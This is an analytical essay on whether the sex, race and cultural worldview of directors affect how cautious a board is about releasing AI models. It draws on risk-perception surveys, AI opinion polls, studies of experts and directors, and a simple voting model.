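Earlier researchers measured each worldview on a separate scale, and many people scored high on scales that were supposed to be opposites. Kahan instead used two scales, so that nobody could count as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. In the 2004 survey, the two scales scored 0.81 and 0.77 on a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1.

A consistent scale may still measure the wrong thing. Several individualism questions ask whether government regulates too much, which is close to asking whether the dangers that regulators cite are real. Several hierarchy questions ask about women's rights and discrimination against minorities, so the scale is bound to correlate with sex and race to some extent. Kahan and colleagues can reply that their scales measure more than party politics, because when the scales were added to the environmental model,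 the coefficient for conservatism fell from −0.19 to −0.06 and was no longer significant. Party affiliation remained a strong predictor, though.

Worldview explains a modest amount of the variation outside the gun debate. Adding it raised the explained variation from 21% to 27% for environmental risks and from 18% to 21% for abortion. McCright and Dunlap, who were not part of Kahan's group, drew on the same theory in *Bringing Ideology In* and found that conservative white men were less worried about the environment in the Gallup surveys described earlier. However, they measured political ideology, so conservatism alone could also explain their result.

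The evidence is weaker outside the United States. *Truth over identity* (2022) tested the theory on 44,378 people in 21 European countries, Russia and Israel. Egalitarians and solidarists were slightly more concerned about climate change, but cultural cognition, even broadly defined, explained just 3.8% of the variation in beliefs about it and 0.6% of the variation in behavior. Kahan had already conceded that his American questions would probably work badly elsewhere. People in other countries may attach different meanings to a question about welfare cheats, for example, so he argued that researchers must build new scales for each place. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can assume the theory holds for a board in Paris or Seoul without testing it there.

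The best evidence that worldview affects how people interpret information about a new technology is an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, which Kahan describes in the same chapter. About 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing of it. The researchers gave some of their 1,850 participants a balanced account of its risks and benefits and gave the others none. Without the account, an estimated 61% of hierarchical individualists and 61% of egalitarian solidarists thought that the benefits outweighed the risks. With it, the estimates were 86% for hierarchical individualists and 23% for egalitarian solidarists. A board that receives a balanced paper on an unfamiliar AI model is in a similar position, though its members would have to discuss the paper and could question the staff. The researchers randomised who received the account but could not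 randomise worldviews, so something correlated with worldview may have caused the split.

The anthropologist Steve Rayner raised an objection from within cultural theory. He argued that worldviews may belong to institutions, and that people take on the outlook of whichever one they are in. If so, new directors would adopt their company's outlook, and the one they held before joining would hardly matter. Kahan doubts this but says it could be tested by moving people at random between institutions and seeing whether their perceptions of risk change. To his knowledge, nobody had tried.

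### Changing three seats

If three of a board's nine members are hierarchical, individualist white men, the company could replace them with three white women of the same worldview or with three egalitarian white men. The table shows how much each replacement would change the board's average concern, based on the group averages in the 2005 draft and assuming that everyone is typical of their group.

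| Type of risk | Women, same worldview | Egalitarian individualist white men | Egalitarian solidarist white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | +0.10 | +0.16 | +0.21 |
| Guns | +0.12 | +0.17 | +0.33 |
| Abortion | +0.11 | −0.12 | −0.08 |

For environmental and gun risks, adding egalitarian men changes the average more than adding women. For abortion, adding egalitarian men moves the average in the opposite direction. These numbers come from telephone surveys of the public about old controversies, so they can be used to illustrate the theories but not to forecast a vote on an AI model.

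The explanations predict different results from the two replacements. If biology or caregiving is the cause, the women will make the board more cautious but the egalitarian men will not. If present power is the cause, neither change will do much, because all the newcomers acquire the same authority and stake in the company. If trust is the cause, the result depends on how much the newcomers trust the staff, although egalitarians may be quicker to suspect people in authority.

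The worldview theory clearly predicts that the egalitarian men will make the board more worried about harm from industry. Its prediction for the women is less clear. In the survey, hierarchical women saw more environmental danger than hierarchical men, which Kahan and colleagues explained by saying that these women's status comes mainly from the home. But a woman on a technology company's board gets much of her status from business. If the theory is right, she has nearly as much reason as a man to dismiss claims that the business is dangerous, and the +0.10 in the table could fall close to zero.

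A fourth replacement is harder to interpret. The survey included about 28 Black women who were hierarchical individualists, and their average environmental concern was 3.31. Three of them would raise the board's average by 0.23, slightly more than three egalitarian solidarist white men would. Sharing a worldview with white men did not give these women the same level of concern, and the data fit two explanations for this. Kahan and colleagues would say that hierarchical norms tie white men's standing to industry in a way that they do not tie Black women's. Someone who favours the power explanation would say that Black women have had less control over hazards and less benefit from them.

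The theories therefore differ on whether demographic makeup causes caution or only indicates it. In the biological account, sex is a cause. In the trust account, sex and race are proxies, useful only while they correlate with distrust. In the power account, sex and race are causes in society at large, because the way others treat women and minorities makes them vulnerable, but are poor proxies among directors who all have power. Kahan and colleagues argue that sex and race matter only in combination with worldview.

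Adjusting for worldview does not settle why white men report less risk. Growing up Black in the United States may lead people to egalitarian views, which may then lead them to see more environmental danger. If so, race affects risk perception through worldview, and a regression that holds worldview constant will hide that effect. Kahan and colleagues interviewed each person once, so they could not observe whether the worldview or the perception of danger came first.

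Race and sex are useful proxies for worldview in choosing directors only if the link holds among the candidates. Nearly a third of white women in the survey were hierarchical individualists, and a fifth of white men were egalitarian solidarists. If worldview is the main cause, a company could appoint three women and leave its tolerance for risk almost unchanged, or change it considerably by replacing three white men with three other white men whose worldviews differ.

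## Which groups worry about AI, and about which AI risks

Polls on AI show only half the pattern earlier surveys found for other hazards. American women still expect worse outcomes from AI than men do, but white adults are no longer the least worried racial group, and on some questions they are the most pessimistic.

### Men and women

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 22% of men and 11% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years (*Women are more negative about the future of AI than men*, 2026). The polling firm YouGov (2025) asked 1,122 people a similar question on 8–11 August 2025 (margin of error 3.9 points). In a separate survey on 14–16 August, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 people how they felt about AI in general (margin of error 3.8 points).

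| | Men, positive | Women, positive | Men, negative | Women, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: effect on society | 22% | 11% | 36% | 43% |
| Pew: effect on them personally | 29% | 17% | 27% | 33% |
| YouGov, 8–11 August: effect on society | 37% | 28% | 44% | 46% |
| YouGov, 14–16 August: feelings about AI | 34% | 16% | 35% | 43% |

In every row, men and women differ more in how many are hopeful than in how many are gloomy. In YouGov's earlier survey, the share who are gloomy barely differs by sex. In the approval rule, much of the sex gap would therefore be in B, the expected benefit, rather than in the danger. A director who expects little benefit from a model will vote against releasing it more often, even if they see no more danger than their colleagues do. The older hazard surveys asked only how risky things were, so they could not have detected this difference.

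Women also report more worry than men when pollsters ask about it directly. In March 2026, 44% of women and 32% of men were "very concerned" about AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The gap between parties was wider, with 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans very concerned.

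Women's worry about AI probably does not come from knowing less about it. In YouGov's survey of 14–16 August, 68% of men and 44% of women said they understood the issues surrounding AI at least a fair amount. But in Quinnipiac's survey, half of the people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Both surveys measured self-rated knowledge, which may reflect confidence more than learning. Still, the results give no reason to expect that women would worry less if they felt as well informed as men.

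### Race and ethnicity

Pew's February survey also compared racial and ethnic groups. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI*, give these figures for AI's expected effect on society:

| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 43% | 36% | 35% | 24% |
| Positive | 15% | 18% | 15% | 30% |
| Equally positive and negative | 30% | 29% | 32% | 38% |
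| Not sure | 12% | 18% | 18% | 8% |

Asian adults are about twice as likely as white or Black adults to expect AI to have a good effect on society, and they are the only group in which more people expect AI to help them personally than to harm them (41% against 20%). They were still more optimistic after Gottfried and colleagues accounted for gender, age, income and education. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since 70% of Asian adults use chatbots, compared with 46% of white adults, but people who like AI are also more likely to use it. The Asian sample included only English speakers.

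White adults are the most likely to expect AI to harm society, the opposite of the pattern in the older surveys. This is partly because fewer of them are unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer, the difference is modest, with 49% of white adults expecting a negative effect compared with about 43% of Black and Hispanic adults. Majorities of all four groups think AI is advancing too quickly.

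YouGov's survey of 8–11 August 2025 found a wider gap. Half of white respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 38% of Hispanic and 29% of Black respondents. Only 144 Black and 154 Hispanic people answered, so either group's figure could easily be off by 10 points. The 21-point gap between white and Black respondents is still too large to be due to chance alone, but the samples are too small to measure it precisely.

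*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), however, describes race as "an inconsistent predictor" of how Americans respond to AI. It cites a survey in which Black respondents were less likely to choose an AI system over a human provider. The results need not conflict, since someone can expect AI to be fairly good for society and still not want it to handle their own case. But they make it hard to predict what a Black director would think of a particular AI product.

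None of these polls' published tables crosses sex with race, so they can't show directly whether the white male effect holds for AI. But Pew's totals limit what a crossed table could show. If only 34% of white men expected AI to harm society, about 52% of white women would have to expect harm to produce the white average of 43%. White women are roughly three-fifths of American women, so only about 30% of other women could then expect harm if the figure for all women is 43%. White men would still not be the least worried group, and each point off their figure would lower the figure for other women by more than a point. Sampling error could shift these numbers by a few points, and another question might give a different result, but the 1994 pattern does not seem to hold on this one.

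### Gambles, jobs and the sex gap

The polls show that women are warier of AI, but not why. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro, Michael Alvarez, Bart Bonikowski and Peter Loewen tested two explanations, dislike of risk and exposure to job losses, in a study published in the journal PNAS Nexus in January 2026. They surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians from a YouGov volunteer panel in November 2023, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that generative AI's risks outweigh its benefits for them and their communities. Men averaged 4.38 and women 4.87.

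Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* reports that women's average level of concern about AI was about 11% higher than men's, a gap similar to the one in their attitudes to trade. Both averages were just below the midpoint of 5, so the typical woman in the survey was close to neutral about AI.

To measure risk aversion, the researchers asked people to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so anyone who prefers the guaranteed money is risk-averse. This measures risk preference in the strict sense, because the odds are known. More women than men chose the guaranteed money.

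Men and women who took the gamble gave AI about the same risk score. Among people who preferred the certain $1,000, women still saw more risk in AI than men did, so the choice does not fully explain the gap between men and women. But a single choice is a crude measure of caution. It cannot distinguish someone who would settle for $900 to avoid the gamble from someone who would settle for $500, and the women who chose the certain money may have been more cautious than the men who did.

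Exposure to job losses also only partly explains why women see more risk in AI than men. The researchers used education as a rough guide to exposure, reasoning that graduates adapt more easily, and checked their results against measures for particular occupations. Among people without a degree, women were more exposed than men, largely because many do clerical, administrative and service work. People with less education also saw more risk in AI, but ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* notes that women saw more risk than men within each education group. Fortune (2026) reports that women also saw more risk than men whether AI was likely to complement their jobs or automate them.

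In the study's experiment, participants read about a company considering generative AI, and the researchers varied the stated chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%. At 100%, men and women supported adoption about equally. At 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98. Women's support for government intervention also rose as the outlook for jobs worsened, while men's hardly changed. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty".

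This seems to be a difference in preference rather than perception. Everyone at a given level read the same odds, so p was fixed, and women responded as if they wanted a larger margin m before saying yes. If so, this is an exception to the earlier finding that groups differ mainly in how much risk they perceive.

But the experiment does not isolate risk preference. Cutting the chance of a net job gain from 100% to 30% also cuts the expected benefit, so support should fall even among people who do not mind risk. A 30% chance is also no more uncertain than a 50% one, only less likely to produce a good result. A better test of aversion to uncertainty would hold the expected number of jobs constant and vary only the spread of possible results. Participants also had to imagine how bad a failure would be, and a woman in a clerical job could reasonably picture a larger loss, L, than a man in construction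 would. Some participants may not have believed the company's odds.

The study's main survey question, whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, is even harder to classify because the answer depends on B, p, L and m. The difference between 4.38 and 4.87 could come from any of them. In open-ended answers, women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they did not know what AI's benefits were, which again suggests that expected benefit explains part of the difference.

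Men and women differed in their views of AI when a good outcome was not guaranteed, and a board never has that guarantee when it decides on a new model. But the gap did not appear among people willing to gamble for $2,000. If directors tend to be willing to take such gambles, men and women on a board may see AI similarly.

### Extinction, jobs and misinformation

General questions about AI do not show whether women worry more than men about catastrophes, diffuse harms or both. YouGov's survey of 14–16 August 2025 asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Among men, 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 17% of women. By race, the figures were 16% for white, 17% for Black and 20% for Hispanic respondents. All the differences are well within the margin of error.

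Among the same respondents, 34% of men and 16% of women felt positive about AI in general, but men and women were equally likely to name it as a cause of extinction. White respondents were more likely than Black respondents to feel negative about AI (42% against 25%), but no more likely to connect it with extinction.

However, respondents ranked dangers and did not estimate probabilities, so someone who chose nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic might still have thought that AI was quite likely to end humanity. The subgroups are also small enough, at 488 men and 640 women, that the survey could have missed a real difference of about 5 points, which would be large relative to a total of 16%.

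Later polls have asked about the danger more directly. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The Argument, the magazine that ran the poll, gives the full breakdown by group only to paying readers. A YouGov survey about technology in general found that 41% of Americans were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. More Americans were therefore concerned about diffuse harms than about extinction, but these totals do not show whether men and women, or white and Black people, differ more over diffuse harms or over extinction.

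The best comparison of men's and women's concern about diffuse harms covers only one state. Grutzik (2025), *Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed an October 2025 poll of 803 Maryland adults with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The table gives the share of each sex who were "very" concerned. If about half the sample were women, differences between the sexes smaller than about 7 points could easily be due to chance.

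| | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replacing human jobs | 67% | 50% | +17 |
| Education and critical thinking | 72% | 56% | +16 |
| Environmental impact of data centres | 63% | 51% | +12 |
| Police use of facial recognition | 54% | 43% | +11 |
| Decline in personal connections | 57% | 55% | +2 |
| Identity theft or impersonation | 84% | 82% | +2 |
| Misinformation and propaganda | 84% | 87% | −3 |

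The sex gap therefore varies among diffuse harms. It is wide for jobs and education but absent for misinformation, which is just as diffuse. Part of the reason may be that almost everyone was already very concerned about misinformation and identity theft, leaving little room for a gap. That cannot explain the lack of a gap in concern about personal connections, where the figure was a little over half for both sexes. If directors resembled the people of Maryland, a board with more women might pay more attention to job losses than to fake videos.

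Comparing the Maryland poll with YouGov's extinction question suggests that women worry more than men about some diffuse harms but not about extinction. The comparison is rough because one poll asked how concerned people were and the other asked them to choose the most likely dangers from a list.

Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed two waves of a UK government survey, from 2023 and 2024, with 9,172 respondents in total. They found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was especially wide among people concerned about AI's effects on mental health and the environment. Perceived risk to society also predicted women's use more strongly than men's. Men and women who report the same concern may therefore act on it differently.

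People who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others. Travis M., in *Study Report*, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 concerns, from misinformation and job losses to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48. Women were slightly more worried overall, but all the personal traits analysed, including sex, age, education, income and politics, together explained just 8% of the variation. For most individual concerns, the study found no sizeable link with any of these traits, defining "sizeable" as a correlation of at least 0.15. For two groups of equal size, that is a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, so a sex gap as large as the one in the German and Greek survey of mobile-phone radiation could have fallen below the threshold.

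There is even less evidence on race. Grutzik compared only men and women, and Travis M.'s list of traits did not include race. That omission is serious because the power explanation of the white male effect implies a clear prediction about race. If people see more danger where they have less control, Black Americans should worry more than white Americans about biased hiring systems and facial recognition, whatever they think of AI as a whole. Pew's finding that white adults are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society does not contradict that prediction, because it combines every harm and benefit in one answer.

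Worry also does not translate directly into support for restrictions, which is closer to what a board member decides. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* found that more than 60% of respondents in both Spain and Germany supported much stricter oversight of AI safety, with essentially no difference between men and women. Age mattered more, with the oldest group about half a standard deviation more supportive than the youngest.

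## Whether the differences persist among experts and directors

An AI company will look for directors who have run businesses, led research or advised governments, and most of the candidates will have spent decades in organisations run mainly by men. The second premise is that men and women in this small group differ over technological risk as men and women in general do.

### How selection changes a group difference

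Adams and Funk (2011), in *Beyond the Glass Ceiling*, describe three ways sex differences could disappear among directors. Women who dislike competition may avoid the careers that lead to the boardroom. Male executives may promote only women who think like them, and Adams and Funk cite court cases about employers who refused to promote women for acting too "feminine". Women may also adapt to their male colleagues once they are in the job. But selection could widen the differences if companies choose women for qualities they believe men lack.

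Self-selection alone can remove most of the gap in caution between men and women in an industry, even if nobody changes their mind and the industry treats both sexes alike. As a hypothetical example, suppose caution follows a bell curve in each sex, and the average woman is 0.3 standard deviations more cautious than the average man. Suppose also that people enter a risky industry if and only if they are at least 0.5 standard deviations less cautious than the average man. About 31% of men and 21% of women will enter, and the women who do will be only 0.07 standard deviations more cautious than the men.

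The gap can also reverse. If women have to give up more than men for the career, perhaps more of their family life, then only unusually bold women may persist. Suppose women enter only if they are a full standard deviation less cautious than the average man, while the cut-off for men stays the same. The women in the industry will then be about 0.33 standard deviations less cautious than the men, even though women in general are more cautious. A quota could undo some of this by bringing in women who would otherwise have dropped out. Adams and Funk suggest that women who join boards because of a quota will probably fall somewhere between existing women directors and women in general.

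If an industry selects people for something unrelated to caution, such as mathematical skill, the original gap of 0.3 will remain. It will grow if men and women enter for different reasons, for example if men join AI companies to build models and women join to study the harm models cause. Selection can widen or narrow the gap, and only data on experts and directors can show whether it has done either.

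### Scientists and nuclear risk

*Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic, 1997) reports that male scientists saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than female scientists did. The data came from a large postal survey of a random sample of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science who lived in Colorado or New Mexico and belonged to its biological or physical science sections. A gap among scientists is evidence against the idea that women worry more about technology because they know less science. Differences in scientific training did not explain the gap, nor did attitudes to nature, to technology or to what makes a risk acceptable.

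Life scientists saw more nuclear risk than physical scientists did, and this effect added to the effect of being a woman. A board that replaced a male physicist with a male biologist might therefore become more worried about a reactor, even though its mix of men and women stayed the same.

This survey is good evidence that scientific training does not remove the sex gap, at least for nuclear power in the 1990s. It is weaker evidence about boards, because these scientists had chosen their field but no company had picked them for an oversight role. The results can therefore reflect the effects of self-selection and training, but not of promotion.

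### Experts in AI

The largest comparison of men and women who work on AI comes from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Pew had no list of American AI experts to sample from, so it compiled one of people living in the United States who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to trade fairs and meetings on ethics and fairness. Pew emailed 7,933 people between August and October 2024, and 1,013 completed the survey, a response rate of 12%.

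The table compares their answers with those of 5,410 American adults whom Pew surveyed in August 2024.

| | Male experts | Female experts | Men, public | Women, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years: positive | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years: negative | 12% | 23% | 32% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| More concerned than excited | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% |
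| Would one day trust AI with important decisions | 58% | 30% | 18% | 9% |

The shares of male and female experts who expect a positive effect differ by 27 percentage points, compared with 10 points among the public. Only about 210 of the experts were women, but a gap that large is far beyond sampling error. Percentage points exaggerate the contrast between experts and the public, because so few members of the public are hopeful that there is little room for a large gap between men and women. If opinions in each group followed a bell curve, the gap would still be wider among experts, at about 0.7 standard deviations compared with 0.4 among the public.

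Like men and women in the general polls, male and female experts differ more in their positive expectations of AI than in their negative ones. The gap in negative expectations is 11 points, less than half the gap in positive ones, which also varies by subject. In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, a chapter of the same report, 43% of male experts and 18% of female experts expected AI to be good for the environment. For medical care, the figures were 89% and 72%.

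Women were also more likely to think that AI's designers overlook some groups. Among the experts, 69% of women and 48% of men said designers take too little account of the experiences and views of Black adults. This is closely related to diffuse harm, because a designer who overlooks a group is more likely to build a system that treats its members unfairly.

Expertise made a bigger difference than sex. Women who worked on AI were three times as likely as women in general to expect AI to have a positive effect, and more likely than men in general (36% against 22%). If a female AI researcher replaced a male director who thought like the average American man, the board would probably become more optimistic about AI.

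Pew's figures do not show why male and female experts differ. The sample included people from ethics and fairness conferences as well as people who build models. If more of the women came from the ethics side, part of the gap would reflect their field. Barke and colleagues separated sex from field, but Pew's published comparisons do not. The sample is also a poor match for board members. Two in five respondents were students and the same share were under 30, while only about a fifth worked for a private company. Employment matters because 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business.

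For race, the second premise is close to untested. Pew could not compare Black and Hispanic experts with others because too few responded. They made up 2% and 5% of the sample, or roughly 20 and 50 people. With 20 people, a result of 50% could be wrong by more than 20 points in either direction. Pew attributes the shortage to the racial and ethnic makeup of the field. It interviewed 30 of the experts at length, including seven Black and seven Hispanic people, but it used those interviews to gather a range of opinions, not to measure differences. Pew could have compared Asian and white experts, who made up half and a third of respondents, but it did not publish that comparison.

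### Students of computing

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, reached a different result with people at the start of their careers. Between November 2024 and February 2025 they surveyed 139 students and recent graduates, mostly from computer science and data science programmes at one private American university. Respondents rated their concern about 12 risks, such as bias and autonomous weapons, from 1 to 5. They also read about ten uses of AI, such as a system that ranks job applicants, and rated how risky each seemed and how willing they would be to adopt it.

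Male and female students gave the ten scenarios almost the same average risk rating (2.96 for men, 3.00 for women) and did not differ significantly on the named risks. But the men were more willing to adopt the systems (3.55 versus 3.26). In terms of the approval rule, the students seem to have agreed about the danger, p × L, but differed over the benefit B or the margin m. This fits Pew's finding that much of the disagreement is about benefits.

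Yu and colleagues conclude that technical education equalises how men and women perceive AI's risks, but their data cannot establish this. They surveyed each student only once, so they do not know whether the men and women differed before their courses. The students had also chosen to study computing, and men and women who make that choice could already perceive the risks similarly.

The sample is also too small to show that no gap exists. The 95% confidence interval for the scenarios runs from men seeing 0.28 standard deviations more risk to women seeing 0.39 more. That range includes a gap as large as the one in the German and Greek survey of mobile-phone radiation. The difference in willingness to adopt is only just significant (p = 0.046).

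Field of study mattered more than sex in this survey too, accounting for about 13% of the variation in willingness to adopt AI, compared with about 3% for sex. Computing and data students were more concerned than other students about the risks listed in the survey, but also more willing to use AI systems.

### Directors in Sweden

In 2006, Adams and Funk mailed a questionnaire to all 1,796 directors and chief executives living in Sweden who had served at the country's listed companies in 2005. They received 628 replies. Women made up 17% of both the respondents and the whole group. The main analysis covers about 500 people and excludes directors chosen by employees.

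To measure willingness to take risks, Adams and Funk asked each director to imagine winning 1 million kronor (about $120,000) in a lottery. A reputable bank then offers an investment that is equally likely to double or halve the money within two years. Directors could invest nothing, everything or one of four amounts in between, and their choices were scored from 1 to 6. Each krona invested would be worth 1.25 kronor on average, so anyone who invests less than the full amount gives up expected profit for safety.

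The men averaged 2.59 and the women 2.89, which corresponds to the women investing about 60,000 kronor more. The 95% confidence interval for this simple comparison runs from women investing about 5,000 kronor less than men to about 130,000 more. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, and it is not significant even at that level once the analysis compares directors of the same company and adjusts for age, family, education and experience. Sex explains about half of one per cent of the variation. This is weak evidence that women directors are bolder than men, but fairly good evidence that they are not much more cautious.

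The directors whom employees had chosen provide a useful contrast, because they reached the same boards by another route.

| Average investment score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary directors | 2.59 | 2.89 |
| Directors chosen by employees | 2.71 | 2.43 |

Among the employees' representatives, women were less willing to invest than men. This gap is not statistically significant, and its difference from the gap among ordinary directors is significant only at the 10% level. Still, we would expect this pattern if competition for ordinary board seats selects bold women. If an AI company let its staff elect some members of a safety committee, the women elected might have a different attitude to risk from the women a recruitment firm would find.

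Selection seems to affect men too. The Swedish directors as a whole averaged 2.6, while German adults of similar age averaged 1.7 on the same question. National differences may explain some of that gap, but it is about three times the gap between men and women directors.

Adams and Funk also measured values, by describing 40 imaginary people and asking respondents how much they resembled each one. Women directors cared less than male directors about security and tradition and more about stimulation (novelty and excitement). In the Swedish public, women cared more than men about tradition, less about stimulation, and roughly as much about security, so selection had reversed the usual differences in tradition and stimulation and created one in security.

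The women directors were younger than the men, less likely to be married and had fewer children. These differences explain some, but not all, of the gaps in values. Adams and Funk suspect that a business career requires more sacrifices from women than from men, so the women who stay are unusually keen on stimulation. They doubt that serving on boards changed the women, because the gaps remained after adjusting for years on the board and number of seats. The women could still have adapted earlier in their careers.

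Sweden is a difficult place to test whether a sex gap disappears among directors. The 2005 national survey found no significant gap in perceived risk among ordinary Swedes, so there may have been little gap to begin with. Adams and Funk also had no answers to the lottery question from the Swedish public, so they could show that sex differences in values were reversed among directors, but not that a difference in risk preference was. They predict that men and women directors will differ even more in their values in countries where women give up more to have careers, such as the United States.

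### Directors' own money in Norway

Eckbo and Ødegaard (2025), in *Director informativeness following board gender balancing*, studied directors' real share purchases, which put money at risk, unlike answers about an imaginary lottery. Norwegian law requires directors to report trades in their own companies' shares within a day, and the two researchers analysed these reports for companies on the Oslo Stock Exchange from 1997 to 2016. When the financial crisis hit in late 2008, a new quota had just raised women's share of board seats to about 40%. Many of the women therefore owed their seats to the quota, so by Adams and Funk's reasoning they should have been more like women in general than the Swedish directors were.

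Share prices had fallen steeply in the crisis, so buying meant betting on a recovery. Both men and women became more likely to buy, and the crisis had almost the same effect on each in a statistical model of whether a director bought any shares in a given quarter (coefficients of 0.229 for men and 0.227 for women). If the women had been much more averse to risk than the men, they would probably have held back.

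However, the coefficients measure how much the likelihood of buying rose, not how much money each director risked. A director may also buy because of private knowledge of the company, or to reassure investors. Eckbo and Ødegaard designed the test mainly to find out whether women directors were as well informed as men, and they conclude only that women "may not" be more risk-averse. An earlier version of their paper stated more firmly that women directors "are not more risk averse than their male counterparts".

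### Gambles with money and judgments about hazards

The gap appears among scientists and AI experts and is largely absent among directors, but these studies measured different things. Barke and colleagues asked how dangerous a technology was, which concerns p and L in the approval rule. Pew asked mainly what good or harm AI would do, which combines B, p and L. The Swedish lottery fixed the odds and the stakes, so only the margin m could vary, and the Norwegian share purchases depended partly on m. A woman could invest more of her lottery winnings than a male colleague and still think an AI model more likely to hurt people. The results for directors therefore cast doubt on the idea that women bring a general dislike of gambles to a board, but do not show whether women bring a different view of technological hazards.

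Directors' tolerance for risks to outsiders may also depend on their concern for others, because their own money is not at stake. Adams and Funk found that women directors scored about half a standard deviation higher than men on benevolence (concern for people one knows) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Women in the Swedish public also scored higher than men on both, so selection onto boards had not removed these differences.

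Directors' concern for other people, including strangers, was also almost unrelated to their willingness to gamble. Across all the directors, the correlation between universalism, which measures this concern, and the amount invested in the lottery was −0.004.

Suppose a board is considering an AI model with an expected benefit of $240 million and a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $5 billion and outsiders $15 billion. One director gives outsiders' losses half weight and wants the benefit to exceed the expected loss by at least $100 million. For this director, the expected loss is $125 million, so the model needs a benefit of at least $225 million, and the director votes yes. A second director wants a margin of only $50 million but counts outsiders' losses in full. The expected loss is then $200 million and the required benefit is $250 million, so this director votes no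 despite being more willing to gamble.

If women directors tend to resemble the second director, they would be more cautious than men about products that endanger the public but no more cautious about the company's debts or investments. This is a plausible reading of Adams and Funk's results, but Adams and Funk did not ask about technological hazards, and directors who score high on a questionnaire about values may not vote according to those values when doing so would cost the company money.

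### Estimates of extreme risk

For catastrophic risk, the most relevant evidence would be a comparison of male and female AI researchers' estimates of the chance of disaster, but the surveys provide little help. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) breaks down researchers' median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by employer, region and how much they had thought about the question. The median was 5% in both universities and industry. It was 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the question, compared with 5% among those who had thought little.

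Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, twice the figure for those from North America and Europe. On a separate question about whether human-level AI would be good or bad overall, they also gave a higher probability of an extremely good outcome than North Americans did (15% against 10%). Because someone can expect more good from AI and also see a greater chance of catastrophe, the wide gap in optimism between Pew's male and female experts is an unreliable guide to what they think about extinction. Pew asked whether AI would cause major harm to humans, which 20% of experts and 35% of the public thought extremely or very likely, but it did not report the experts' answers by sex.

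The shortage of women in the field makes it difficult to compare male and female experts. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, 91% of respondents were men. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on a more balanced panel of 272 specialists in AI risk, including 71 women and 184 men. Even with a panel of that size, researchers could reliably detect a sex gap only of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than most gaps found in surveys of the public.

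## How members' views turn into a board's decision

Suppose a nine-member board releases an AI model if at least five members vote yes, and each member votes independently. If all nine are men and each has a 63% chance of voting yes, the chance of exactly k yes votes is

C(9, k) × 0.63^k × 0.37^(9−k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. The chances of five, six, seven, eight and nine yes votes are 23.4%, 26.6%, 19.4%, 8.3% and 1.6%. They add up to 79%, so the board approves about four models in five.

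Now suppose four women, each with a 36% chance of voting yes, replace four of the men. The table shows each way of reaching five yes votes.

| Men voting yes | Chance | Women's votes needed | Chance of getting them | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 0 | 100% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 29.1% | at least 1 | 83.2% | 24.3% |
| 3 | 34.2% | at least 2 | 45.5% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 20.1% | at least 3 | 13.6% | 2.7% |
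| 1 | 5.9% | 4 | 1.7% | 0.1% |

The last column adds up to 53%, so the four women cut the chance of approval by 26 or 27 points. But 63% and 36% are the shares of male and female AI experts who told Pew that AI would have a positive effect on the United States, not how they would vote on a particular model. Someone can be hopeful about the next 20 years of AI and still reject a particular model.

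If men approve with probability 0.60 and women with probability 0.55, the same calculation gives 73% for nine men and 69% for the mixed board. In both examples, the board's chance of approval falls by about as much as the gap between a man's and a woman's probability of approving. This holds only when the vote is likely to be close, so a board's makeup matters most for proposals that already divide its members. If men approve with probability 0.9 and women with probability 0.8, the board's chance of approval falls only from 99.9% to 99.6%.

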